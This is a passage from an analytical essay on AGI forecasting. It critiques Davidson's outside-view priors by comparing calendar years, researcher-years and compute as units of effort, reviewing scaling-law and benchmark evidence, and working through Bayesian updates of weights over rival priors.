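The source of the support matters more. Jones's model describes research in general, so a person isolated from AI since 1956 could learn the model and the evidence for it without learning how AI works. Davidson's evidence for X, by contrast, comes from AI itself, and compute has no comparable record in other fields. The defender can fairly point out that the claim about equal chances for each 1% of technical progress has little support, but this is true for both researcher-years and compute, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

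To compare how sensitive the forecasts are, keep the first-trial probability for calendar years at 1/300 and vary the main inputs specific to each unit:

| Unit | Inputs varied | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Start-time, from 5000 BC (reweighted) to 2000 | 2.7% to 4.8% |
| 1% more cumulative researcher-years | Growth of AI research, 3% to 21%; typical growth, 4.3% or 8.6% | 1.8% to 11% |
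| 1% more compute, exchange-rate version | X from 1 to 10; typical growth as above; spending of $100 million or $100 billion | 2.6% to 22% |

The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest for calendar years, about six times the lowest for researcher-years, and about eight times the lowest for compute. By this measure, compute is the most sensitive unit, but researcher-years are nearly as sensitive. A critic who accepts researcher-years can't reject compute for its sensitivity alone, and has to rely mainly on the lack of support from other fields.

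The reply also doesn't explain the gap between the estimates. Changing the unit alone barely moves the estimate, and the rest of the gap comes from claims about what compute achieves. If the gap came from an arbitrary choice of scale, as in the cube factory, neither estimate would deserve more trust than the other. The claims about compute could be true, but the defender needs evidence about compute to show it, and the fact that other units carry assumptions isn't such evidence.

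## The reply that compute has predicted AI progress

Evidence about what compute achieves has improved a great deal since Davidson wrote. AI systems trained with more compute are usually more capable, and researchers can predict roughly how much more. A defender of compute-based priors can therefore argue that, whatever anyone assumed in 1956, compute has proved to be a good measure of progress.

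### From scaling laws to capability indices

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) made the case from history. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. OpenAI's paper on scaling laws (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) added measurements for language models. It tracked a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and found that loss fell as a power of training compute C:

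loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

By this formula, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Text is partly unpredictable, so later researchers subtract the loss that no model could avoid and fit the power law to the rest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, get an exponent of 0.093 for small modern language models, so ten times the compute removes 19% of the remaining loss. They cite an exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which gives 30%, but that study used different training text and split it up differently. The pattern seems reliable, though the exact rate differs between settings. Because the researchers chose how much compute to use, these experiments leave little doubt that more compute lowers loss when the method stays the same.

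Test scores are a noisier outcome. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. With release period and developer held constant, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. But compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores among all the models, and 45% among those from major developers.

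The paper's headline figure is much higher, with compute explaining 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from using the fitted formula to divide up the scores of two top models, Llama 2 70B (the best model in the dataset up to September 2023) and GPT-4.5 (from early 2025). By this calculation, compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, enough to explain the whole improvement.

This comparison probably exaggerates the growth in compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Llama 2 70B was not the world's best model at the start. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate. It is eight times the figure for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's records. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, then by the same formula compute accounts for at most 88% of the improvement, which is still most of it. Mertens and colleagues get similar results when they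 leave out every model whose estimate comes from that source.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a cleaner test, because they measured capability without using compute at all. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C here is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Nothing in this formula forces capability to depend on compute, but the estimates rise roughly in a straight line with its logarithm. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each built by one recipe at several sizes, ten times the compute added an average of 0.39 units. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so this is worth between eight and nine months of progress.

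Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch AI's data that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues warn that information about training compute has been scarce since 2024. A comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes the same shortage for closed models, especially recent ones. The relationship is therefore least certain for recent models, which matter most to a forecast made today.

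Compute also predicts the best performance people can get from a model better than it predicts the model's initial performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that a larger model often scores below a smaller one after its first stage of training, but that the best performance anyone achieves after further training rises steadily with compute. This suits Davidson's unit, since only the best system has to qualify as AGI. However, when the paper reduces many benchmarks to a few underlying factors, only the first clearly rises with compute.

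### Compute against better algorithms

Developers have also learned to do more with the same compute. If efficiency triples, a developer needs a third as much compute to reach a given level of capability. Where capability depends on the logarithm of compute times efficiency, the share of a year's progress that comes from better algorithms is

log a / (log a + log c)

where a and c are the factors by which efficiency and training compute grow in a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in compute of four- to fivefold a year. They also collect earlier estimates of efficiency, including ones by Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024), by Whitfill and others (2025) and by Ho alone (2026). The last column below assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold.

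| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Share of progress from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, first stage of training, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 33% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, first stage of training | 3-fold | 42% |
| Whitfill and others, whole process | 3.5-fold | 45% |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark index | 6-fold | 54% |
| Ho (2026), whole process | 10-fold | 60% |

The true uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues give a range for algorithmic improvement from none to 50-fold a year, which would put algorithms' share anywhere from zero to 72%. The share is hard to estimate partly because underestimating the benefit of compute means overestimating the benefit of algorithms, since the two must add up to the progress that occurred.

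On the middle estimates, compute accounts for about half of AI progress, which still makes it a key driver. But the compute prior adds trials only when the compute record rises, so on those estimates it leaves out the other half.

Gundlach and colleagues give the defender a way to recover some of that half. They trained small language models with an older design, the LSTM, and with the transformer, which largely replaced it after 2017. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grew with scale because loss fell faster for the transformer. Suppose the avoidable loss is aC^(−p) with the old method and bC^(−q) with the new one, where q is larger than p. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs

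(a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p)

Dividing this by C gives the gain in efficiency, which rises with C.

Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, the innovations they studied together give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. At small scale, the innovations together gave less than a 100-fold gain. Some of the progress that other studies attribute to algorithms therefore also depended on growing compute.

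The extrapolation is long, since their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. They also say the exact figures could be sensitive to how well the LSTM scales. But most of the gain comes from the two scale-dependent changes even when they vary the gap between the exponents by a quarter.

If the finding is right, it supports the importance of compute but undermines the fixed exchange rate in Davidson's model, because the same discovery is worth far more compute to a large developer than to a small one. X is based on an ImageNet study that measured how much the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had fallen, so it reflects what research was worth at that level of performance. That value could be quite different at the compute levels his forecast covers.

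### Compute outside the largest training run

Developers now use compute in ways that the size of the largest training run doesn't capture well. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. This is part of development, so Davidson's measure should include it, but public compute estimates often don't. Mertens and colleagues, for example, calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of training text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so its effect is hard to compare with that of ordinary training.

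Running a finished model also takes compute. "Reasoning" models use a lot of it to work through a problem before answering. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to such models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute for the first training stage would. Davidson counts no trials from compute used to answer questions. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they lacked data on this compute. When they included those models, frontier progress looked less dependent on scale.

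The same trained model can have several scores, depending on its effort setting. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu 2026) analyses a leaderboard that lists many models at more than one setting. Training compute can't explain any of the difference in score between two entries for the same model.

Reasoning models also disrupted a forecast based on past trends. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in capabilities from September 2024 and slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecaster who tracked only the largest training run would have had little warning of this shift.

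Most of the compute used in research doesn't go into final training runs either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that those runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A constant share wouldn't matter for Davidson's count, because total compute and the largest run would grow at the same rate. But the uses of compute can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding systems for internal use had grown 100-fold in six months.

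Even a complete count of FLOP would miss some of the change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models a more extreme case, in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research and progress speeds up while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Progress speeds up in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. The model leaves out limits on training and experiments, so 49% shouldn't be read as a forecast. But if progress did speed up this way without larger training runs, a count of trials based on record-breaking runs would not increase.

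### What else was rising

Compute and the number of researchers both grew over time, so data on released models can't easily separate the effects of compute, researchers and time. Zhu's results show this for the best recent systems. Across 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, one main factor accounts for most of what the scores have in common, and release date alone explains about half of that factor's variation.

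Zhu then removed the influence of release date from every benchmark. The main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no fall. For 58 models with known training compute, removing date lowered the share by 16.5 percentage points, while removing both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu thinks this is probably because later models also tend to be larger. A defender can't use data like these to prefer compute to calendar years as a predictor, though the result doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

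The better evidence comes from cases where compute varied but little else did, such as the scaling experiments and the Llama families. They support the objection's second premise, that more compute brings AGI nearer, to the extent that lower loss and higher scores bring it nearer. They can't show how far research would have got if compute had stopped growing, or how much compute would have achieved without new methods.

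Gundlach and colleagues also fit their scaling laws only from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, whereas the history that Davidson counts starts at a little under 10⁶ FLOP. Sutton's examples suggest that computation mattered earlier too, but they don't establish the compute prior's assumption that the first ten orders of magnitude were worth as much as the next ten.

### From benchmark scores to AGI

Ho and colleagues found a straight line, with equal percentage increases in compute bringing equal gains on their index. This seems to support Davidson's assumption that every 1% rise in compute improves AI technology by a fixed percentage.

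But whether two gains are equal depends on the index. Ho and colleagues also compare their scores with time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a person. By their formula, the 0.39-unit gain from ten times the compute multiplies a model's time horizon by about four. The same increase in compute therefore adds a fixed amount to one measure and multiplies the other, and a forecaster can't tell from either how much closer AGI is.

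The gains may not be constant even on a single test. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers into halves by compute. Ten times the compute tripled the odds of a correct answer in the lower-compute half, but multiplied them by only 1.6 in the higher-compute half. With 61 models in each half, this is weak evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't support constant returns.

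Davidson's assumption that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same chance of producing AGI fits the evidence less well. If capability rises predictably with compute, AGI looks more like a level that systems are approaching than an outcome that each trial might produce. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar planning assumption, that general capability will not make large jumps as inputs such as compute and research effort gradually increase. On this view, a rise in compute that falls short of AGI still brings the next attempt closer to it. Davidson's trial-based versions instead lower the chance of success after each failure.

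Benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Even a model that led every benchmark could fall short of AGI. The defender therefore has good evidence that compute improves test performance, but much less evidence about how far test performance is from AGI.

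### Whether anyone could have chosen compute in 1956

Davidson chose the compute unit in 2021, after nearly a decade in which large neural networks had done very well. Many other quantities had also grown since 1956, including computer memory, electricity use and the number of scientific papers. Someone who looks back for a quantity that rose with AI progress is likely to find one, and its good fit is then partly a result of the search.

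A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on whether years or compute is the right measure, and thinks AI's record is four times as likely if it is compute. Updating on that record raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80% for compute. If the forecaster had already settled on 4 to 1 because of that record, using it again would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, without any new evidence.

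This problem doesn't affect evidence that appeared after the choice. Most of the models in the recent studies came out after Davidson's report, and larger ones have continued to do better. That is a fair test of the claim that compute drives capability, but not of the prior, which concerns only whether AGI will have arrived. None of the versions of the prior that Davidson used made AGI likely by 2026.

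To avoid hindsight entirely, a forecaster would have needed a reason in 1956 to choose compute. The best-known forecast of the period focused on storage instead. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with 10⁹ binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes, would imitate a person well enough to fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. He thought computers probably didn't need to get faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

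Turing saw the problem as mainly one of programming. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they wasted nothing. That is 3,000 years of skilled work, a measure much closer to Davidson's researcher-years than to his compute unit. Turing also suggested building a simpler machine and teaching it like a child, but he expected people to supply that effort too. A forecaster who took his advice in 1956 would probably have counted storage or labour.

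I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, paid more attention to hardware. In 1965 he thought the first machine to surpass human intelligence would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and in 1970 he wrote about hardware on the scale of the brain. So people could take hardware seriously without knowing that deep learning would succeed. But a brain-scale target rests on a theory about what intelligence requires. It suggests that success depends on reaching a particular level of hardware, and gives no reason to think that every 1% increase in compute since 1956 had the same chance of producing AGI.

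A forecaster in 1956 could therefore have listed compute as a plausible unit, but had no good reason to prefer it to storage or labour.

### The dilemma and two ways out

Without the evidence from AI, compute is one plausible unit among several. That evidence makes compute much more credible, but it consists of results from AI research, which the person in isolation isn't allowed to see. Using it can therefore improve the compute-based forecast, but doesn't make the forecast an outside view.

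The simplest response is to keep the forecast but stop calling it an outside view, since the scaling experiments are better evidence than most of what goes into Davidson's first-trial probability. But a forecaster who accepts test scores as evidence that compute matters has no principled reason to ignore other evidence about AI, including what those scores show about current systems and which tasks those systems still fail.

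The other way is to find support for the unit in other technologies. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tried something like this for costs in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, fitted several formulas to the earlier data, and checked how well each predicted later costs. In one formula, a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In another, Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and those from Moore's law were almost as good.

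The two were close for a simple reason. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g and cost falls at a steady rate m, then

cost ∝ e^(−mt) ∝ (cumulative production)^(−m/g)

so both laws fit the same data equally well. They give different forecasts only when production speeds up or slows down. For the same reason, a forecaster can distinguish years from compute only when the growth of compute changes pace.

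Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of improvement in AI capabilities had changed. In their best fit, it nearly doubled from about April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models. To tell whether progress tracks compute or calendar time, a forecaster would also need to know whether the growth of training compute changed then. The acceleration itself is uncertain, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

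Even without looking at AI, a forecaster has some reason from the results of Nagy and colleagues to think that accumulated effort may predict progress slightly better than time does. This supports using researcher-years more than it supports using compute, because the closest equivalent of Davidson's compute unit would be the largest single batch that anyone had produced, not the total produced so far. Their study also concerns how quickly existing products get cheaper, not when an invention first appears.

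In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso attributed between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. They also found that steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. These findings begin to provide the record of similar cases that the compute unit lacked, and they fit with counting percentage increases. However, two of the five cases are AI, and all five are problems that people already used computers to solve, so a forecaster who puts AGI in this class has assumed that it is a similar kind of problem.

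A larger study could include fields where people expected computing to help and it didn't. It would also need to record when each field reached some ambitious goal, since that is what a prior for AGI has to predict. Until someone does such a study, evidence from other technologies only modestly supports using compute as the unit, and the evidence that makes this choice persuasive still comes from AI.

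### How much a prior matters in late 2026

A prior matters most when a forecaster has little other evidence. In 1956 nobody could observe a system that did a wide range of cognitive work, but forecasters now can, and they can measure how quickly such systems are improving. Tadepalli cites the evaluation organisation METR, which measures the length of software and research tasks that the best models complete with a 50% success rate. METR found that this length has doubled every four to seven months.

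With failures counted to the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.6% under the calendar-year prior and 5.5% under the exchange-rate version of the compute prior, using Davidson's higher spending forecast. If a forecaster judges that present AI capabilities are 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the calendar estimate rises to 35% and the compute estimate to 54%. If they are 100 times as likely, the estimates rise to 73% and 85%.

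The choice between years and compute still matters, especially when the evidence is only moderately strong. But it changes the odds by a factor of about 2.2, while the evidence in these examples changes them by a factor of 20 or 100. Thoughtful people could easily disagree about the evidence by more than a factor of 2.2, so forecasters would probably gain more from assessing current systems than from choosing a unit.

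That assessment is difficult too. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in compute and scaling laws useful signals but warn that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. They recommend deciding in advance which observations would change a forecast, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Anyone can check for these without agreeing on a unit of effort.

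Someone who starts from the compute prior also has to avoid counting evidence twice. Compute looks like the right unit partly because large models have succeeded, so some of that success is already included in the 5.5%. A forecaster who starts from calendar years can use the whole record once, including what it shows about compute.

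## Spreading belief over rival units

A forecaster who can't decide between years, researcher-years and compute can give each unit a weight, meaning the probability that it is the right one to count in, and take the weighted average of the forecasts. This seems to weaken the objection a good deal, because the forecaster now claims only that compute might drive progress towards AGI. Davidson reaches his overall estimate of about 8% this way.

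A hyperprior is a set of weights over several priors. The weights are beliefs too, so evidence should change them. The isolated forecaster's main evidence is that AGI hasn't arrived, so a prior that made AGI likely by 2020 should lose weight to one that didn't.

### Davidson's weights

Davidson gives three sets of starting weights:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
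| Researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Resulting chance of AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |

He sees a reason to give researcher-years and compute less weight, since they involve more speculation, and a reason to give them more, since they use more of the information in the letters. He finds the two reasons about equally persuasive, so in the central case he gives the three units the same weight. The weight on impossibility also represents the view that AGI needs so many separate breakthroughs that a century of work has almost no chance of producing it.

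The weights account for only part of the range in the table, because the low and high cases also change other inputs, including the first-trial probability. With all other inputs at their central values, the low weights give 4.1% and the high weights give 8.7%.

Davidson adds that the starting weights must ignore the failure to build AGI so far, since the update will account for it. A prior must not get less starting weight for having predicted AGI in the 1980s. This rule is hard to follow, and Davidson chose his weights by intuition in 2021, when he knew that AGI had not been built.

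### One update by hand

Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on two priors, calendar years and the exchange-rate version of compute with X = 5. As judged in 1956, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was 299/363, or 82%, on the first and 27.3/(27.3 + 17.7), or 61%, on the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the chance that the prior gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

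- years: 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, which becomes 57%
- compute: 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.305, which becomes 43%

If the largest training run costs $100 billion by 2036, the two priors put the chance of AGI by then at 4.2% and 12.3%. The mixture gives 0.57 × 4.2% + 0.43 × 12.3%, or 7.7%. Davidson's code gives 7.8%, or 8.4% if the weights stay at 50% each.

The same failures have lowered the forecast twice, once inside each prior and once through the weights. This isn't double counting, because the forecaster is unsure both which unit is right and how hard AGI is when measured in that unit, and failure is evidence about both. It does make the overall forecast fall slightly more after failure. In one of Davidson's examples, a single prior with half a virtual success starts at 1/300 a year and falls to 1/500 after a century of failure. An equal mixture of 1/200 and 1/600 also starts at 1/300, but falls to 1/550.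 Raising the virtual successes from 0.5 to 0.65 cancels the difference.

### The red button

Davidson changed his mind about updating the weights after working through an example about a red button. He had at first thought that updating was optional and that fixed weights might be better. Leaving the weights alone might look more modest than revising them on such thin evidence.

Suppose God has flipped a coin. If it landed heads, each press of a button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability of heads should fall to 17%, because silence is more likely under tails, and the chance of a pop on the second press should fall to 14%. Someone who kept the probability of heads at 50% would still put the chance of a pop at 40.5% after any number of silent presses.

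Davidson shows that this is inconsistent as well as stubborn. In a simpler version, one theory gives every press a 50% chance of a sound and the other gives every press no chance. Alex puts 50% on each theory and never changes these weights, so he thinks there is a 50% chance that the button will ever make a sound. But if someone asks him about one press at a time, he says 25% each time. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75³, or 42%, so the chance of a sound in the first three is 58%. He therefore thinks a sound is more likely in the first three presses than in all presses combined.

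If Alex bets at these odds, he is certain to lose money. Someone can sell him a ticket for 58 cents that pays a dollar if any of the first three presses makes a sound, and buy one from him for 50 cents that pays a dollar if any press ever does. Alex loses eight cents on the trade, and whenever his ticket pays a dollar, he owes a dollar on the one he sold. Updating after each silent press removes the problem. The weight on the first theory drops to 1/3 after one silent press and 1/5 after two, so the chances of a sound on the first, second and third presses are 25%, 17% and 10%. The chance of a sound within three presses is then 44%, the same answer Alex would get by averaging the theories' forecasts for all three presses.

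The problem remains even if the first theory's chance of a sound falls after each failed press, as the chance of AGI does under the AGI priors. Davidson also tries Laplace's rule as the first theory, so that its chance of a sound falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4. With fixed weights, the chance of a sound in the first four presses is still 51%, although the chance of ever hearing one should be at most 50%.

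The inconsistency is very small for AGI by 2036. With fixed weights on the two priors above, averaging their forecasts for the whole period gives 8.3%, and averaging them year by year gives 8.4%. The argument is a good reason to update the weights, but it doesn't show what the initial weights should be.

### What failure penalises

Davidson repeats the exercise with other priors in the second place, always starting with 50% on calendar years and assuming the higher spending forecast for compute:

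| Second prior | Its weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 44% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 43% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 38% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Compute, X = 1 | 23% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Compute, evolution anchor with late start | 55% | 13% | 14% |

Among the priors that start in 1956, the one with X = 1 gave the highest probability of AGI by 2020, at 76%, so updating on AGI's absence removes more than half of that prior's weight. The evidence is weak for priors that gave lower probabilities. AGI's absence is only about 1.4 times as likely on the calendar-year prior as on the compute prior with X = 5, so a forecaster who began with far too much weight on either would still have far too much after updating.

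The evolution anchor gains weight, though it gives AGI by 2036 as high a probability as X = 1 does. Because it has a minimum of 10²¹ FLOP, the failures of earlier decades don't count against it. By the formula, it gave a probability of 89% to no AGI by 2020, more than the calendar-year prior did. That raises its weight to 52%. Davidson gives 55%, which would require the prior to have put the probability of no AGI by 2020 at almost 100%, as if no failures had counted yet. Another of his tables is consistent with the 89% figure. It pairs the same prior with the belief that AGI is impossible.

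In a sense the evolution anchor's weight is justified, because it ruled out AGI at low levels of compute and none appeared. But Davidson set the minimum level of compute when everyone already knew that AGI hadn't appeared below it. By the same scoring, a prior that excluded AGI before 2021 and made it certain by 2036 would do as well as the belief that AGI is impossible, since both assign a 100% chance to no AGI before 2021. The lack of AGI so far can't count against a prior that excluded it over that period, and the evolution anchor excludes it because of a claim about brains, which is among the assumptions most open to the objection.

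More failures have since counted against the evolution anchor. The largest training run now uses close to 10²⁷ FLOP, six orders of magnitude above the minimum. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 was 77% under the evolution anchor and 81% under calendar years, which puts the anchor's weight at 49%. The weight moved by three points in those six years, while compute grew about 3,000-fold.

The update doesn't test the choice of unit either. The version of the compute prior that treats past growth in compute as ordinary made the absence of AGI by 2020 exactly as likely as the calendar-year prior did, so it never loses any weight. The update lowers the weight of priors that made early AGI more likely, whichever unit they use. Testing the unit would require evidence of whether AI improved in step with compute or with something else, and the letters don't report how much AI improved.

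### How much the mixture owes to compute

Applying the formula to Davidson's central case, with a $1 billion training run by 2036, shows where the estimate comes from:

| Prior | Starting weight | Weight in 2020 | Its chance of AGI by 2036 | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, X = 5 | 5% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
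| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 7% | 10.8% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolution anchor | 15% | 18% | 16.2% | 2.8 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The total is 7.4%. Davidson gives 7.5% in one place, 7.3% in a footnote and "about 8%" in his summary. Compute starts with 30% of the weight but contributes 3.9 percentage points, a little over half the total. The evolution anchor alone contributes more than researcher-years do, though it starts with half as much weight.

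Someone who rejects compute and puts 45% each on years and researcher-years gets 5.1%, or 5.5% if the weights stay fixed. Someone who keeps 30% on compute but gives all of it to the exchange-rate version gets 5.8%. The hedge therefore protects a forecaster reasonably well against being wrong about compute as such, but much less well against being wrong about evolution. Between the extremes, the estimate rises by about 0.75 percentage points for every ten points of weight moved to compute in Davidson's proportions.

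Including compute can now raise or lower the probability of AGI, depending on spending. With failures counted to the end of 2026, Davidson's mixture gives a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036 without compute. Including compute changes this to 2.9% if the compute record only reaches the level he expected $1 billion to buy, and to 4.4% if it reaches the level he expected $100 billion to buy. The estimate is slightly lower in the $1 billion case because much of the growth that raised the compute priors' estimates in 2021 has already happened.

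### Whether a weight is innocent

Spreading belief over rival units does answer a crude form of the objection. Giving compute no weight would require certainty that it is the wrong unit, and someone in isolation has no grounds for that certainty. They could reasonably wonder whether each doubling of compute helps about equally. A forecaster can give that idea some probability out of ignorance, without relying on a theory of AI progress.

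"Some probability" could be 5% or 50%, and that choice moves the estimate by more than three percentage points. Neither common sense nor treating the units equally settles it, because equal treatment gives different answers depending on how many units are listed and how finely the forecaster divides them. If each of the five priors in the last table gets 18%, compute has 54% of the weight and the estimate rises to 8.4%. Adding computer memory as a fourth unit lowers compute's share. Anyone who defends 30% by pointing to the success of large models is using the evidence from AI that the prior was supposed to leave out.

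The mixture still depends on the assumption about compute, but only in proportion to the weight that assumption gets. This is better than relying on it completely, and it makes the disagreement numerical, so a critic who would give the assumption 10% instead of 30% can work out how the result changes. But the mixture is not neutral between people who disagree about compute.

### Doing without weights

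A forecaster could instead report each unit's result without combining them. Davidson reports the results separately in his executive summary before he combines them, and Epoch AI's explainer treats the three units as separate frameworks. Each result is then conditional on its unit being the right one, and the forecaster doesn't have to say how likely that is. It would also help to report the exchange-rate version of compute separately from the biological versions.

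Listing the estimates separately leaves the weighting to readers, who may do it badly. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare for AGI needs a single probability, even if it is rough. Davidson wanted to compare his result with Karnofsky's earlier estimate of more than 10%. Only one of Davidson's three central figures, the one for compute, is above 10%, so a separate list would not have settled the comparison.

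Another approach is to discount a prior for each assumption it adds. The researcher-year prior adds one assumption to the calendar-year prior, and the exchange-rate version adds another. Suppose a forecaster gives each added assumption a 50% chance of being right and sets aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The calendar-year prior then gets 45% of the weight, and the other two get 22.5% each. After updating, the mixture gives AGI a probability of 5.2%.

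This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't a theorem. Adding a condition to a claim can't make it more probable, but the calendar-year prior isn't the compute prior with a condition removed. It makes a rival claim, that every year has the same chance, which is false if compute matters and grows unevenly. The 50% is also a judgment. The biological versions, which matter most to the central estimate, don't build on the other two priors, so they need their own discount.

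### Counting labour and compute together

Mixing priors treats the units as rivals, of which only one is right. That is an odd way to describe research, which uses people and computers at once. Among his ideas for future work, Davidson suggests defining a trial as a 1% increase in

L^α × C^(1−α)

where L is labour, C is compute and α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour. He leaves open how to choose the first-trial probability.

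One way is to keep his comparison with a typical field and assume that such a field's combined input grows by 4.3% a year. The odds of AGI then reach 50% after the combined input has grown by 5.5 factors of ten, the same as for researcher-years. If L is cumulative researcher-years and C is the compute record, the combined input grew by 2.9α + 17.7(1 − α) factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. Since the exchange rate X is α/(1 − α), X = 5 corresponds to α = 5/6.

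| α | AGI by 2036, $100 million | AGI by 2036, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (researcher-years only) | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| 5/6 (X = 5) | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.7 | 10.5% | 15.8% |

The last row uses the exponent on cognitive labour from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which sets it at 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending in American data. The other 30% covers all non-labour costs, not just computing, so a labour exponent of 0.7 probably overstates the importance of compute in research generally, though AI research may be different.

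A joint unit removes some of the oddities of counting compute alone. If the compute record stops growing, further research still produces trials. A forecaster who thinks compute hardly matters can move α towards 1, whereas raising X in the exchange-rate version drives the forecast towards zero. But α now plays the role of the weights, and the forecaster still needs a basis for choosing it. The estimates are also higher than for researcher-years alone, because growth in compute is added to growth in research rather than treated as an alternative to it.

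The formula also assumes that doubling compute always raises the joint input by the same percentage, however few researchers there are to use it. In economic terms, it assumes σ = 1, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the joint input, and at zero the two can only be used in fixed proportions.

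This makes a large difference when one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important in a joint input, and compute then grows 100-fold while labour stays the same. The joint input grows tenfold if σ = 1, about 35-fold if σ = 2.58, just under twofold if σ = 0.5, and not at all if σ = 0.

### Estimates of substitution

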